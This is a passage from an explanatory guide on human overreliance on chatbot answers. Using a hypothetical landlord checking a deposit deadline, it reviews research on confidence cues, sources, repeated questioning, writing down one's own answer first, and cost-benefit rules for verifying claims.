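The reliability of a confidence percentage depends on the model, the question and the way she asks, however precise the number looks. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which the confidence models stated when prompted was less accurate than the confidence read from their internal probabilities. They also cite work in which suitable prompts produced well-calibrated percentages for short factual answers.

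A high percentage can also change how confident the reader is in her own knowledge, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes. If the chatbot says it is 95 percent sure of the 45-day deadline, the landlord may become surer that she knows the law.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Reasons seem more substantial than a confident tone, since a reader can at least examine them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested their effect in August 2024 on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, helped by a fictitious AI called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's explanations came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and its sources came from the AI search engine Perplexity. The table shows how often people ended up with the same answer as Theta:

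| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answer was therefore often what people already believed, so the differences between rows are more informative than the high rates of agreement.

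Explanations raised agreement whether or not Theta was right, so they were not much help in telling correct answers from wrong ones. They were also easy to produce for false answers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, it supplied an explanation for all 12 questions. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in ordinary use, because a model that has written an answer tends to continue with text that supports it. If the landlord asked why her city allows 45 days, her chatbot might reply that landlords need time to collect repair quotes, a reason that would sound just as sensible if the answer were 21 or 30 days.

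An explanation is more useful for judging an answer when it contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. People still agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. Because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, other differences between the questions may account for some of that gap. The other nine explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction to find.

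Sources were the only addition that made people agree less with wrong answers and more with right ones. 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

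Conditions were also unusually favourable because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was false. In other work that Kim and colleagues cite, AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made unsupported claims, and ChatGPT invented references.

A source can reassure people without improving their judgment. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a 7-point scale. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read retrieved passages while checking claims were more confident than people who read only a model's explanation, both when their judgments were right and when they were wrong. A citation is much stronger evidence once the reader has opened the source and found the claim there.

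### Ask the same question afresh

Asking a question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. The landlord should type the same neutral question into five new conversations, with the chatbot's memory turned off so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. She should ask "What is the deposit deadline in my city?" rather than "Is it 45 days?", which invites agreement. She should then compare the meaning of the answers, not their wording.

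Suppose she asks how much notice she must give before entering a flat. The five invented replies are 24 hours, 48 hours, 24 hours, two days and 24 hours. "48 hours" and "two days" are the same answer, so the count is three to two. Liu and Cohan used a similar method to estimate their models' confidence:

confidence in an answer = 1 − (number of fresh answers that contradict it ÷ number of fresh answers)

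Two of the other four replies contradict the first one, so its score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The landlord has to look this rule up.

Asking the chatbot the same question five times is a much better check than asking twice. Suppose it picks among 45, 30 and 21 days with the invented probabilities used earlier, 40, 35 and 25 percent. Two fresh answers will agree about 35 percent of the time, even though the model is very uncertain. Three will all agree about 12 percent of the time, and five less than 2 percent.

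Five answers can agree and still be wrong. If the model gives 45 days a probability of 95 percent because most other cities use that figure, all five answers will be 45 days about 77 percent of the time. Repeating the question averages out random variation but not a consistent error, just as weighing yourself five times doesn't correct a faulty scale. If the chatbot searches the web, all five conversations may also rely on the same outdated page. The answers would then agree regardless of the city's current ordinance.

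Readers tend to give agreement too much weight. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT with GPT-4o in June 2024. The participants answered each question once, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8. One reason they gave for being more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

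Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is a poor substitute for asking in a new one, because the model's earlier answer is still part of its input. Follow-up questions may also give the user a false sense of having checked. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded 77 people working with a GPT-4 chatbot that contained planted errors. Some of those who accepted many errors would hesitate, ask a follow-up question and then accept the false information anyway.

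### Learn where a model tends to fail

The question can be a better guide to whether an answer is reliable than anything in the answer. If the landlord knows that her chatbot is weak on local rules, she could decide before reading its reply to check any deadline it gives. Researchers have tried to teach people where a model tends to fail, at first with disappointing results. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues used software to group GPT-3.5's errors on academic questions and describe what each group had in common, then taught users the descriptions. People who then answered questions with the model's help did no better than before.

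Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They found that the errors did follow patterns, which ruled out one explanation. GPT-3.5, for example, was wrong at least a third of the time in every mathematics subject they examined. The software's descriptions were a more likely cause. A model rated how well descriptions matched known patterns, and those from the 2023 method scored at most 3.25 out of 5. Descriptions produced by showing GPT-4o the errors and asking what they had in common scored as high as 4.5, though the results varied widely.

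Another problem was how Mozannar and colleagues measured success. People may recognise that a model will probably get a question wrong and still be unable to answer it themselves, just as the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment couldn't improve on answers they had reason to doubt. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the AI for each question, and compared their choices with whether the AI answered correctly. Of the 20 people they taught the original descriptions from 2023, 18 improved on this measure.

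This evidence is encouraging but limited. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and no untaught group did the task twice for comparison. The lesson also made people worse on some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting the model's result rose from 13 to 87 percent on "global facts" but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit. A rule such as "check every number of days in a local law" is probably safer than "the chatbot is bad at law", because the landlord can easily see when it applies.

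### Which features deserve attention

No experiment has compared all these features with one another, so the order below is a judgment from separate pieces of evidence.

| Rank | Feature | Value as evidence | Usual effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source | High if opened and found to support the claim, low if left closed | Raises confidence even when few people open it |
| 2 | Fresh answers to the same question | Disagreement is a strong warning, agreement only modest support | Repetition reassures people |
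| 3 | A contradiction within the answer | A strong warning, but many false answers have none | Makes some people doubt, though most still accept the answer |
| 4 | A hedge | A reason to check, though the exact phrase means little | Strong, and different across languages |
| 5 | A stated percentage | Uncertain until tested on similar questions | Can change people's confidence in themselves |
| 6 | Assured or plain wording | Little | Strong |
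| 7 | A consistent explanation | Little when the reader can't check its steps | Raises acceptance of true and false answers alike |
| 8 | Length | None shown | Raises confidence |

The results in the middle of the table vary most between models. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but two Llama models were not. Asking twice also helped more with some models than with others. Failure patterns differ between models too. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 failed often enough for the pattern to be worth teaching, but only one for GPT-4o.

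The effects on readers are likely to last longer because they depend on people's habits, although most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. If the landlord changes chatbots, she still shouldn't treat length or polish as evidence that an answer is true, but she can't assume that the new one's hedges and percentages mean what the old one's did.

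## Write down your own answer before you ask

Once the hypothetical landlord has read "45 days", she can no longer find out what she would have answered without the chatbot, or whether she would have answered at all. People who face a hard question alone often admit that they don't know, but they rarely admit it when an AI's answer is available, even if that answer is wrong.

### What becomes of "I don't know"

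*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five online experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, each question, though the researchers never told them its name.

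In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI abstained on 36 percent of the questions, while those with access to it abstained on 6 percent. About one in ten requests to the model had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using model answers recorded in advance. This time the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

The other three experiments also measured accuracy, and about half of the participants in each earned money for it. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In the experiment with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, as summaries do above many search results. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtraction:

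| Experiment | Without AI: don't know | Right | Wrong | With AI: don't know | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, unpaid | 17% | 28% | 55% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 812 people, paid | 21% | 33% | 46% | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| 843 people, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| 843 people, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| 853 people, unpaid | 35% | 27% | 38% | 1% | 7% | 92% |
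| 853 people, paid | 39% | 27% | 34% | 7% | 14% | 79% |

In the first row, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 34 points. About 16 of those points came from questions people would otherwise have left unanswered. The other 18 came from questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, so the AI's answers also replaced correct answers that people knew or could have guessed.

The paper reports how often people asked the AI (5.4 times out of 6 in the unpaid group of that experiment), but not how often they copied its answers. We can roughly check this using the recorded AI answers, three for each question. The researchers describe all 18 as incorrect, but in one, the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, which their scoring key accepts. In another, the football team has white shirts with blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied whatever appeared would therefore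 have scored between 6 and 11 percent. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7 and 11 percent, about what we would expect if nearly everyone copied.

The 812 people also rated their confidence after each question. Without AI or payment, their ratings averaged 30 percent and they got 28 percent of the questions right, so the overconfidence gap was only 2 points. With AI, their ratings averaged 76 percent and they got 10 percent right, a gap of 66 points. (The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the paid groups. In the unpaid groups it rose to about two and a half times its level without AI.)

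### Why the researchers wanted a bad adviser

If the AI had usually been right, participants would have been sensible to give up "I don't know", and the experiments couldn't have distinguished sensible reliance from overreliance. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose details that people rarely write about online, where a model that learned from text would probably invent an answer.

Because of this choice, the study can't show how accurate people are when they use AI in ordinary life. If the model had got five of the six questions right, the same copying would have raised scores from 28 percent to about 83 percent. In July 2026 the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions. All three got the hardest one, about a character's car, wrong but were often right on the others.

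Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they also argue that, because the advice was wrong, people who stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. The participants didn't know the advice was wrong, and nothing in the experiment indicated that it was. Confidence of 76 percent would be about right for a tool that answers three in four film questions correctly, and some participants may have had good reason to expect that accuracy from a chatbot. If so, their mistake was to apply a general impression of AI to questions on which it didn't hold. The landlord makes the same mistake when she trusts a chatbot on her city's deadlines because it is good on general principles.

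Capraro told IBM's magazine, IBM Think, that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasts it with earlier research on human advisers, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards the adviser's. The comparison is loose, because partial movement is possible when estimating a number but not when choosing between a cat and a monkey.

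### What payment restored

Payment made people who had access to AI more careful. In the experiment with 843 people, they asked for advice 4.5 times out of 6 instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 percent. They also abstained more often, 8 percent of the time instead of 2. The advice was the same for both groups, so the improvement must have come from how people used it.

But that was far below the 41 percent of paid participants without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but none of the three experiments supported this. Payment increased abstention by roughly the same amount with and without AI, so the gap between the groups barely changed.

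People with AI also lost more money under the payment rule, an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for people without AI. Someone who left every answer blank would have lost nothing. The stakes were small, since people could gain or lose at most 60 cents, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether a larger sum or a threat to someone's reputation would have a larger effect.

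Reminders may also have mattered. In the experiment with 812 people, the researchers explained the payment once, at the start, and it had no clear effect on how often people abstained. In the next experiment, they repeated the explanation beside every question, and people abstained more often. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but the landlord could easily write the consequences of a mistake next to any question about a deadline.

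### When people can work out the answer

Nobody can work out a turtle's colour by thinking, so the film questions can't show whether people stop thinking when thinking would have helped. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought can correct. In an invented example of the same type, a flat and a parking space together cost 1,100 a month, and the flat costs 1,000 more than the space. The tempting answer is that the space costs 100, but it costs 50.

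In their three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people each worked on seven such problems. Those with AI could open a chat with GPT-4o whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without AI solved 45.8 percent of the problems. Participants with AI solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. The 25-point gain with a correct AI includes problems on which participants did not open the chat, so the effect of consulting it was probably larger. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking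 Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own business school, reports the 25 points as the gain when people consulted a correct AI.

The AI was right about half the time, yet its advice still helped on balance. The two scores with AI average about 51 percent, five points higher than people scored alone. Their confidence rose more, from 65 to 77 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by about six points.

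#### How much of this is surrender?

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person delegates one step and stays in charge of the reasoning. Across all the experiments, they classify as surrender 73.2 percent of the cases in which someone consulted the AI and its answer was wrong.

That figure is probably too high. The wrong advice was always the answer that comes to mind first, and people without AI got more than half of the problems wrong, so many of those who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake alone. A better estimate starts from the drop in accuracy, which was 14 points across all problems. If wrong advice affected only the 53 percent of problems on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points, which is still a serious loss but much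 smaller than the follow rate suggests. The experiments also recorded only people's answers, so someone who carefully checked the explanation but missed the flaw counts as having surrendered.

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In the theory behind the term, Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which can support the other two or replace them. But the experiments don't show that psychology needs a third system, because any theory in which people take advice predicts that their accuracy will rise and fall with the adviser's.

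*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) addresses the objection that there is nothing new to explain, since people raised similar alarms about writing and calculators, which shifted mental work around without ruining anyone's abilities. Its main reply is that a personalised AI, unlike a calculator, builds up a model of its user. That may matter over years, but it can't explain these results, which came from single sessions with an unfamiliar assistant.

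Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. They are concerned about people who don't know when or why they have deferred.

#### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per problem. On the one problem each person had to solve without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. It didn't make people open the chat more often, and it had no clear effect on how selectively they followed the advice. Under the time limit, people who used the AI at least twice solved 71.3 percent when it was right, which more than made up for the lack of time, but only 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

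The third experiment gave some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each problem whether they had been right:

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |

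With a reward and feedback, people rejected wrong advice twice as often and followed right advice slightly more, so they weren't simply becoming suspicious of everything. But their performance without AI also improved a lot. Compared with working without AI, people given wrong advice did 12 points worse when they had no reward or feedback, and 19 points worse when they had both. That difference could easily be chance, but the figures give no sign that wrong advice harmed motivated people less. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped.

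### Whether expertise protects

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

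Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on a scale covering the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the next steps, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

These averages understate the harm, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If the physicians did as well as the other group on those three, their first choice was right in only about 62 percent of the flawed cases. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained physicians, so the 20 hours of training may have helped, but not enough.

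*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and others in which experience made a clearer difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82.3 and 45.5 percent of the time. Wrong suggestions therefore reduced the very experienced readers' accuracy much less, though more than half of their ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was.

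*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The landlord is a novice, and local law is hard for her to check from memory, so both findings suggest she is at greater risk than the physicians.

### The procedure

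She can't acquire ten years of experience before asking a question, but she can keep her own judgment from disappearing. Before she types the question, she writes down her answer, how confident she is and why she believes it. Then she asks the chatbot, without mentioning her answer, since that would invite it to agree. If she changes her mind, she writes down what changed it. An invented entry might look like this:

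| | |
|---|---|
| My answer | 21 days |
| Confidence | 60 percent |
| Reason | The previous owner's lease said three weeks |
| Chatbot's answer | 45 days |
| My answer now | Open until I have read the ordinance |
| What changed it | The chatbot disagrees but gives no source |

The written answer makes the disagreement visible. Without it, she might read "45 days" and feel that she had thought roughly the same. The entry about what changed her mind should name something she could show another person, such as a passage in the ordinance or a mistake in her own reasoning, and not just that the AI sounded sure.

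"I don't know" has to count as an answer, and for a beginner it may be the most useful one. If she writes it down and a minute later is certain the answer is 45 days, she can see that her belief rests entirely on the chatbot. She should be strict about writing it whenever she doesn't know, because asking for a confidence rating may encourage guessing. In the one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues that collected confidence ratings, unpaid people without AI abstained on only 17 percent of the questions, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the other experiments. The researchers suspect the ratings were the reason.

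Her reason should include where the belief came from. If she thinks the answer is 45 days because the same chatbot told her so in March, its agreement today adds very little evidence.

#### Whose answer to prefer

Writing an answer down doesn't make it right, and the landlord may become attached to it. In research on human advisers, people who start with their own view tend to give advice too little weight, which helps when the advice is bad but means they benefit less from good advice.

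The invented chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right. If the landlord alone would get half of those 90 right and half of the other 10, only the chatbot would be right on 45 questions, and only she would be right on 5. If she sticks to her own answer on one in five of each group, she saves one right answer and loses nine. She then scores 82, instead of the 90 she would get by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

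She therefore needs some idea of how reliable each side is on the type of question. Call the probability that her own answer is right p and the probability that the chatbot's is right q. When the two answers differ,

odds that she is right rather than the chatbot = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

This assumes that their errors are independent and that no particular wrong answer is especially tempting. On the deposit deadline, her 60 percent confidence gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that she is right, and the chatbot, which is right on half of the local questions, has odds of 1 to 1. Dividing her odds by the chatbot's gives 1.5 to 1 in her favour, which is too close to rely on either answer, and both may be wrong. On a general principle where the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, the same confidence gives odds of about 13 to 1 against her, and she should normally change her mind.

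The sum is only as accurate as p and q. If she is overconfident, p will be too high and she will keep wrong answers too often. She can take p from her calibration test and q from a record of how often the chatbot has been wrong.

### Does a pause before the answer help?

Designers of decision software use the term "cognitive forcing" for features that make people think before they accept a system's output. The software might show advice only on request, delay it, or ask for the user's own answer first.

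Showing advice only on request seems to do little by itself. Two of the film experiments differed only in whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically. Unpaid participants abstained on 2 percent of the questions when they had to ask and 1 percent when they didn't. With payment, the figures were 8 and 7 percent. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so small differences mean little, but having to click for the answer clearly didn't restore people's willingness to say "I don't know".

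A delay can help if people use it to search their memory, as they may have done with the slowed-down version of Google. But making someone wait doesn't ensure they think about the question. Some people in Liu and colleagues' experiment hesitated but still accepted the planted errors.

In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) asked 50 American physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and then reconsider their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Having the first answers lets researchers, or a hospital, see exactly which decisions the AI changed. But all of the physicians answered first, so the study can't show whether doing so made them better at judging the advice.

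Participants in the month-long news study by Rani and colleagues also judged each item before discussing it with the chatbot. Committing to an answer first didn't stop most of those who were wrong from changing their minds, but it didn't prevent the later decline on new items either. The chatbot never argued for a wrong answer, so the study can't show whether judging first helps people resist one.

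The case for writing an answer first is partly an inference. People using AI replace their own correct answers with the AI's, as well as filling in answers they would have left blank. A written note records what they had in both cases, but the landlord still has to decide whether to act on it.

Other designers add warnings instead of asking people to answer first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of a trial with ChatGPT-5.1, describes a cue about the model's usual accuracy combined with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Unlike writing down every answer, this could save people effort on the easy cases. But it works only if the colours match how likely the model is to be right, and readers would probably follow misleading colours as readily as misleading phrases. Because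 the trial combines the two cues, it can't show which of them matters.

### Who will keep it up

If writing down an answer first is voluntary, the people who most need to do it may be the least likely to. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who trusted AI more lost more accuracy when it was wrong. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who did better on a short reasoning test, lost less. People who trust the chatbot may see no reason to write their own answer first, so the habit may be mostly taken up by people who already like to work things out.

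Trainers can build this step into the work with a form that requires the trainee's answer before giving access to the AI. The form should accept "I don't know" without penalty, or trainees will type anything to get past it. Instructions alone may not be enough, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots.

Software companies have less reason to add such steps. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction to AI tools. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites it for the view that commercial design exploits people's reluctance to think by removing every obstacle. A company that makes users write their own answer before they read the AI's also risks losing them to a competitor that doesn't.

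The landlord also has to weigh the annoyance of writing entries. If each one takes 40 seconds and she asks 30 questions a day, she spends 20 minutes a day on them and will probably stop within a week. Writing entries only for the three questions where a mistake would lose her money or a tenant's goodwill takes two minutes. She can skip the rest, such as how to word a friendly reminder.

Even then, she can start doing this step without thinking. Marcoccia and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, tested people in single sessions, so their results don't show what happens after months of correct answers from the chatbot, when writing down her own begins to feel pointless. If every entry in the notebook has a confidence of 50 percent, or the last row always reads "the chatbot explained it", she is filling in the form without judging anything. She would do better to write fewer entries and give each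 one a real answer.

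## Choose which claims to check, and what to check them against

In her invented notebook entry, the landlord treated the deposit deadline as unsettled until she had read the ordinance. But a long chatbot answer may contain a dozen claims, and looking them all up could take longer than reading a book on tenancy law, so she has to choose which ones to check.

### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when

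chance of error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

The time a check takes and the harm it could prevent have to be measured in the same unit, and minutes work well. Suppose a claim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a check would find 80 percent of such errors, and acting on the error would waste 120 minutes. The check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes. If the chance of error is only 2 percent, the check is worth up to about 1.9 minutes. A three-minute look at the city's website makes sense in the first case but not in the second.

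Here are three of the landlord's claims, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of error | Check | Chance it finds the error | Worth up to | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits are due back in 45 days | 50% | 240 min | Read the ordinance online | 95% | 114 min | 2 min |
| The city's registration fee is 40 | 50% | 10 min | Read the city's fee list | 95% | 4.8 min | 2 min |
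| Ordinary wear justifies no deduction | 1% | 240 min | Ring the housing office | 90% | 2.2 min | 15 min |

A mistake about wear would be as serious as one about the deadline, but it is too unlikely to justify a 15-minute call. The fee is worth checking, even though a mistake about it would matter little, because the chatbot is often wrong about local figures and the fee list is easy to read.

Learners should give more weight to the harm an error could do than people who need an answer only once do. If the landlord copies a wrong rule into notes she will use for ten tenancies, she may repeat the mistake several times.

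The formula is for deciding when to check an answer, not when to rely on one. If the chatbot's answer is that the local judge usually sides with landlords, and she has no way to verify this, she has no chance of finding an error, so checking isn't worthwhile. She still shouldn't base a decision on the claim, because being unable to check it doesn't make it more reliable.

### When you don't know the chance of error

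A novice rarely knows how likely a claim is to be wrong. If months of fluent answers have made her overconfident, she will also set the chance too low and check too little. Eventually she can estimate it from her own past checks. Until then, she can turn the formula around and ask how likely an error would have to be:

chance of error needed = cost of checking ÷ (chance that the check finds it × cost of the error)

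For the deadline, this is 2 ÷ (0.95 × 240), or about 0.9 percent. She only needs to know whether the true chance is above 1 percent, so it doesn't matter whether it is 5 percent or 50. For the call about ordinary wear, the figure is about 7 percent.

She can often answer that simpler question by looking at the type of claim. She has more reason to doubt a claim if it is about something rare, recent or local, or if it contains an exact figure or reference.

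*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows several of these weaknesses. The researchers gave 1,042 questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, without web access. One of the ten hardest was a multiple-choice question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which the researchers think was too recent for the models' training. Only one model answered it correctly. Two others of the ten depended on the text of a 2014 resolution that the researchers hadn't supplied. Average accuracy was 81 percent in labour law but 71 percent in procedural and administrative law. When models cited a legal provision in their written answers, only about half of the citations were correct. The rest named the wrong provision or one that doesn't exist.

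A chatbot can be wrong even when a question looks easy. Manrique and colleagues found that models were most reliable on questions of medium complexity. They did worse on difficult legal reasoning and on simple questions, which included basic definitions and which authority is responsible for something. A person who can reason about a law has usually learned these basics first, so the landlord might wrongly assume the same of a chatbot.

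### Checking one answer, step by step

Suppose the chatbot writes, "Under section 12 of the ordinance, you must return the deposit within 45 days, with an itemised list of deductions, or pay the tenant double." The landlord should first split this into four claims: that section 12 covers deposits, that the deadline is 45 days, that she has to supply an itemised list of deductions, and that the penalty is double the deposit. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is only about an 81 percent chance that all four are right.

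Splitting the sentence also stops one confirmed claim from making the others look confirmed. If the landlord opens the ordinance and finds that section 12 is about deposits, she still hasn't confirmed the 45 days. Manrique and colleagues used a similar method to grade some of the written answers. A language model split each expert's answer into single ideas, marked the essential ones, and looked for each idea in the answers under test. For the landlord, the essential claims are the deadline and the penalty, because they would change what she does. But checking a list of claims won't show her what the chatbot left out, such as whether the 45 days start when the tenant moves out or when he returns the keys.

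Next, she should open the source the chatbot cites and check that it exists, applies to her city, is still in force and contains the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six invented case citations, which they would have discovered by looking up any of the six. Tools that search real documents before answering need the same checks. Manrique and colleagues cite research finding that commercial legal research tools of this kind in the United States answered between 17 and 33 percent of questions incorrectly.

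Counting the references in a chatbot's answer is no substitute for opening one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine chatbots several times in July 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten references every time, probably because of a fixed setting.

If the chatbot cites nothing, or cites a page she has no reason to trust, the landlord needs an independent source. Two sources are independent if a mistake in one would not cause the same mistake in the other. If she finds the 45-day deadline on a letting agency's blog, in a forum post that links to the blog, and on a website whose owner copied the forum post, she has found only one independent source, because the other two would repeat the blog's mistake. If she traced the number back, she would reach the blog and then,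 if the blogger looked up the law, an ordinance, which might be another city's. Her own city's ordinance is the best place to check because it sets the deadline.

The last step is to redo any calculation and test any code or formula. If a tenant leaves on 14 March and the deadline is 21 days, the landlord can count forward on a calendar to 4 April. If the chatbot wrote her a spreadsheet formula for deductions, she can try it on a tenancy she has already worked out by hand. These checks catch nearly all arithmetic errors but not wrong starting numbers, such as a 45-day deadline when the real one is 21 days.

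### Leave the page to judge its source

Professional fact checkers judge whether a website is trustworthy by leaving it almost at once and searching for what others say about the organisation behind it, while most people read the website itself. The fact checkers' method is called lateral reading. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed it by watching 10 fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites.

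In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, but its website has an official-looking logo and a neutral description of its work. The researchers gave 2 points for an accurate, well-supported description of each organisation. On the College, the fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students judged the College's site more reliable than the Academy's. One fact checker searched for the College's name after eight seconds on its page, and returned to the article more than a minute later, knowing who had published it.

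The groups were small, and the task rewarded finding out who runs a website, which fact checkers do for a living, so the result doesn't show that they would be better at noticing a wrong deadline. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be luck, and the historians' low scores suggest that skill in judging printed documents doesn't easily transfer to websites.

Schools can teach lateral reading. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, half the students in a government course at six high schools in one American district learned it in spring 2019, and the other half followed the usual curriculum. The researchers' summary, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, reports that the first group improved significantly at judging credibility. The leader of the research team wrote in Education Week (2023) that these students "nearly doubled" their ability to make wise choices compared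 with their peers. That could still be a modest gain if they started as low as the Stanford undergraduates. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* notes that Swedish students may find lateral reading difficult, especially those who think they are already good at it.

The landlord can use lateral reading on the pages her chatbot cites. If the chatbot links to a guide to deposits, a quick search might show that the publisher sells letting software in another country. Lateral reading checks the publisher, but even an honest publisher can have an outdated page. She should also skip any AI summary at the top of her search results, because that is another model's answer rather than an outside source.

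### Why rereading finds so little

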